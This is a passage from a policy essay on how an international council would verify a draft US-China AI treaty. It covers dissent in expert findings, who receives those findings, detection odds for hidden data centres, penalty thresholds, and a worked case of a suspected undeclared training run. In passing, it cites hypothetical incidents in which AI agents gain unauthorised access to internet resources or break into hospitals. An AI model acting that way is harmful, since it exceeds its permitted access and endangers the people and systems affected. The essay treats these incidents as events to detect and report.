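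### Data, findings and dissent

A council could send out measurements and leave governments to interpret them, as the nuclear test-ban organisation does. It would then accuse nobody, but members without their own experts would depend on whichever powerful government explained the data to them first.

A finding gives those members something they can use, but it can hide disagreement among the experts who wrote it. If every expert had to accept every sentence, they might agree only on something vague. If the council published dissents, the majority could write a clear finding and those who disagreed could give their reasons. The American missile estimate of 1961, for example, recorded the Air Force's higher numbers.

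An accused government's expert could dissent every time, and its diplomats would quote the dissent as proof that the science was uncertain. The council could reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to say which measurement they disputed and what evidence would change their minds. Other experts could check a claim that a meter was faulty between March and May, for example. A dissenter who said only that the evidence was insufficient would be less convincing.

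Whenever the council reports that it found no violation, it should also say how likely it was to detect one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating, and the council never raises false alarms. If the council catches 80% of cheating, a report that it "found no undeclared training" lowers the government's estimate to about 5%. If it catches only 20%, the same report is nearly worthless, because the estimate falls only to about 17%.

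Nobody knows this figure with much confidence for hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites one analysis suggesting that investigators can detect a facility with the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, but says the analysis doesn't establish how small a facility could be and still be found. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 H100s, one-tenth of the capacity in the analysis, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> in about 11 days, and the council might never find it.

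### Who receives the findings?

Under the draft treaty, information from surprise inspections goes to the Executive Council, which consists of the United States and China unless they admit others. This limits leaks and lets the two governments settle a misunderstanding quietly, but it also lets them suppress a finding that embarrasses them both. The head of the technical body may give details to all members or to the public if this seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. However, either government can veto the body's decisions, and the two together can dismiss its head, so the head would risk dismissal by publishing an unwelcome finding.

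Sending findings to every member makes them harder to suppress but also increases the risk of theft. Publishing them would make them awkward for a government to ignore, because its own journalists could read them. However, an accused government would also find it awkward to back down in public, even if it were willing to stop the activity.

The council could set a timetable in advance for releasing its findings. The accused state would see the evidence first and have a few days to reply. All members would then receive the finding, and after perhaps 60 days the council would publish it without trade secrets or the names of sources. If publication were automatic, nobody would need the courage to order it, and a state that wanted a delay would have to ask for one openly. But states with a lot to hide would be less likely to join a council with this rule.

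The council should deliver warnings faster than accusations, and who receives a warning should depend on the danger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of the United States and China. A flaw that let AI agents break into hospitals would concern every member, and the council could describe it to all of them without saying where the break-ins happened.

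### Consultation or penalty

In the draft treaty, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on AI hardware.

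The size of the penalty affects how much evidence a government should want. Suppose acting against a real violator would gain it *G*, and acting against an innocent state would cost it *L*. It should act only if the probability of a violation is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). With invented numbers:

| Response | *G* | *L* | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 9 | 1 | 10% |
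| Impose sanctions | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| Bomb the data centre | 10 | 90 | 90% |

A government that was 70% sure would support sanctions but not bombing. If the treaty made bombing the automatic response, the same government would have to vote against the finding to prevent the bombing. Greater danger lowers the threshold for bombing. If bombing the right building would prevent a catastrophe, so that *G* was 90 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 50%.

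A government's own interests can affect whether it accepts a finding. One that would lose a large customer through sanctions, for example, has a motive to find fault with the evidence. If the council's findings are kept separate from decisions about penalties, that government can at least accept the facts and argue about the response. Past disputes can't show how much this would help, because the governments that rejected findings usually had several motives.

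Consultation has a serious drawback for AI, because a developer could use those five days to finish a training run or delete the evidence. The council could order the operator to preserve its records as soon as somebody complained. It could also base its first response on a refusal to cooperate, which Baker and colleagues suggest a treaty could treat as a violation in itself. A refusal to admit inspectors is easy to establish because nobody has to interpret power readings. However, an innocent state might also refuse inspectors to protect military secrets, so the penalty should be mild at first.

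Incident reports could use similarly plain triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings but also many more of them.

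Some monitoring devices could also enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues mention a switch that would let the United States or China permanently shut down the other's AI chips, though they don't include it in their draft. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use. A government that might accept a device to monitor its data centres would be much less likely to accept one that could also shut them down.

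### One suspected training run, two designs

Suppose members must declare any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A close ally of the United States has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which it says run existing models for customers. Customer demand normally rises and falls during the day, but the council's power meters show the chips working steadily, day and night, for 20 weeks.

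At the rate Scher and colleagues give, the chips could have performed 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time. The operator's records account for 0.15 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which leaves 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> unexplained, just over the limit. But if the estimate of the total could be off by 20% either way, the unexplained part is between 0.85 and 1.35 × 10<sup>26</sup>. It might also consist of many small jobs that nobody had to declare.

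#### A council run by two powers

The first design follows the draft treaty, except that its limit is stricter. Washington and Beijing are the only members that receive the power readings. Chinese analysts notice the steady load, and China asks the host for an explanation. Five days later the host replies that an engineering firm has been running simulations and forgot to report them.

China asks for a surprise inspection, which needs the consent of both powers. The United States can therefore protect its ally by refusing, and it has to give a reason only to China. If it agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom it and China have approved. The inspectors look for checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and for signs that the chips worked together on one task.

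Their report goes to the Executive Council, where the United States could again block a finding. China would then have strong suspicions but no official finding to support them. The draft treaty lets a state take protective action on "credible evidence", and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. China is supposed to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies, but it could still end up launching a cyberattack on the American ally's data centre because the United States used its veto to protect that ally.

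#### A council open to all members

In the second design, every member receives the power readings. Neutral staff lead inspections, with American and Chinese specialists on the team. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing board votes to stop it, which is the rule for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council publishes its findings along with any dissent, and a finding leads to consultation before anyone proposes a penalty.

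Analysts in several countries notice the load. The host knows from the start that everyone can see it, so it has more time to prepare a story. But the host can't change readings that other governments already hold, and its American ally can't stop the inspection alone. The host uses managed access to hide its customers' files, and the inspectors choose which recorded outputs to audit.

The team finds no checkpoints. The network records show that nearly all the chips exchanged data continuously for 17 weeks, which is normal for a single large training run but unusual for separate simulations. The team reports that an undeclared run "very probably" took place, but that it can't be sure the run passed the limit. The American specialist dissents, saying a large simulation could produce the same traffic. The council asks the host to let its staff repeat part of the simulation on the same chips.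 If the host's story is true, the repeated simulation's power use and traffic should match the original records.

Each government would still have ways to reject the result.

| Government | Where it could reject the result | What would make that costly |
|---|---|---|
| The host | It could refuse entry, or say that the total falls within the margin of error | A rule that refusal is itself a violation, or a repeated simulation that doesn't match the records |
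| The United States | In the two-power council, it could veto the inspection or the finding. In the open council, it could cite its specialist's dissent | An American signature on the report, or data that American universities could analyse |
| China | If the inspectors cleared the host, it could say they had seen only what the host wanted to show | A Chinese signature, and proof that Chinese specialists had chosen which records to audit |
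| Brazil | In the two-power council, it could dismiss the affair as a quarrel between rivals. In the open council, it could accept the finding and refuse to impose sanctions | The same conclusion from its own experts and from both rivals |

The open council gives the United States fewer ways to protect its ally quietly, which is also a reason for the United States not to join. The two-power council would be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it would be least useful when one of them was the suspect. If the data centre were in Texas or Guizhou, the accused government could itself veto the inspection. The open council could at least record that inspectors had asked to enter and been refused by the government.
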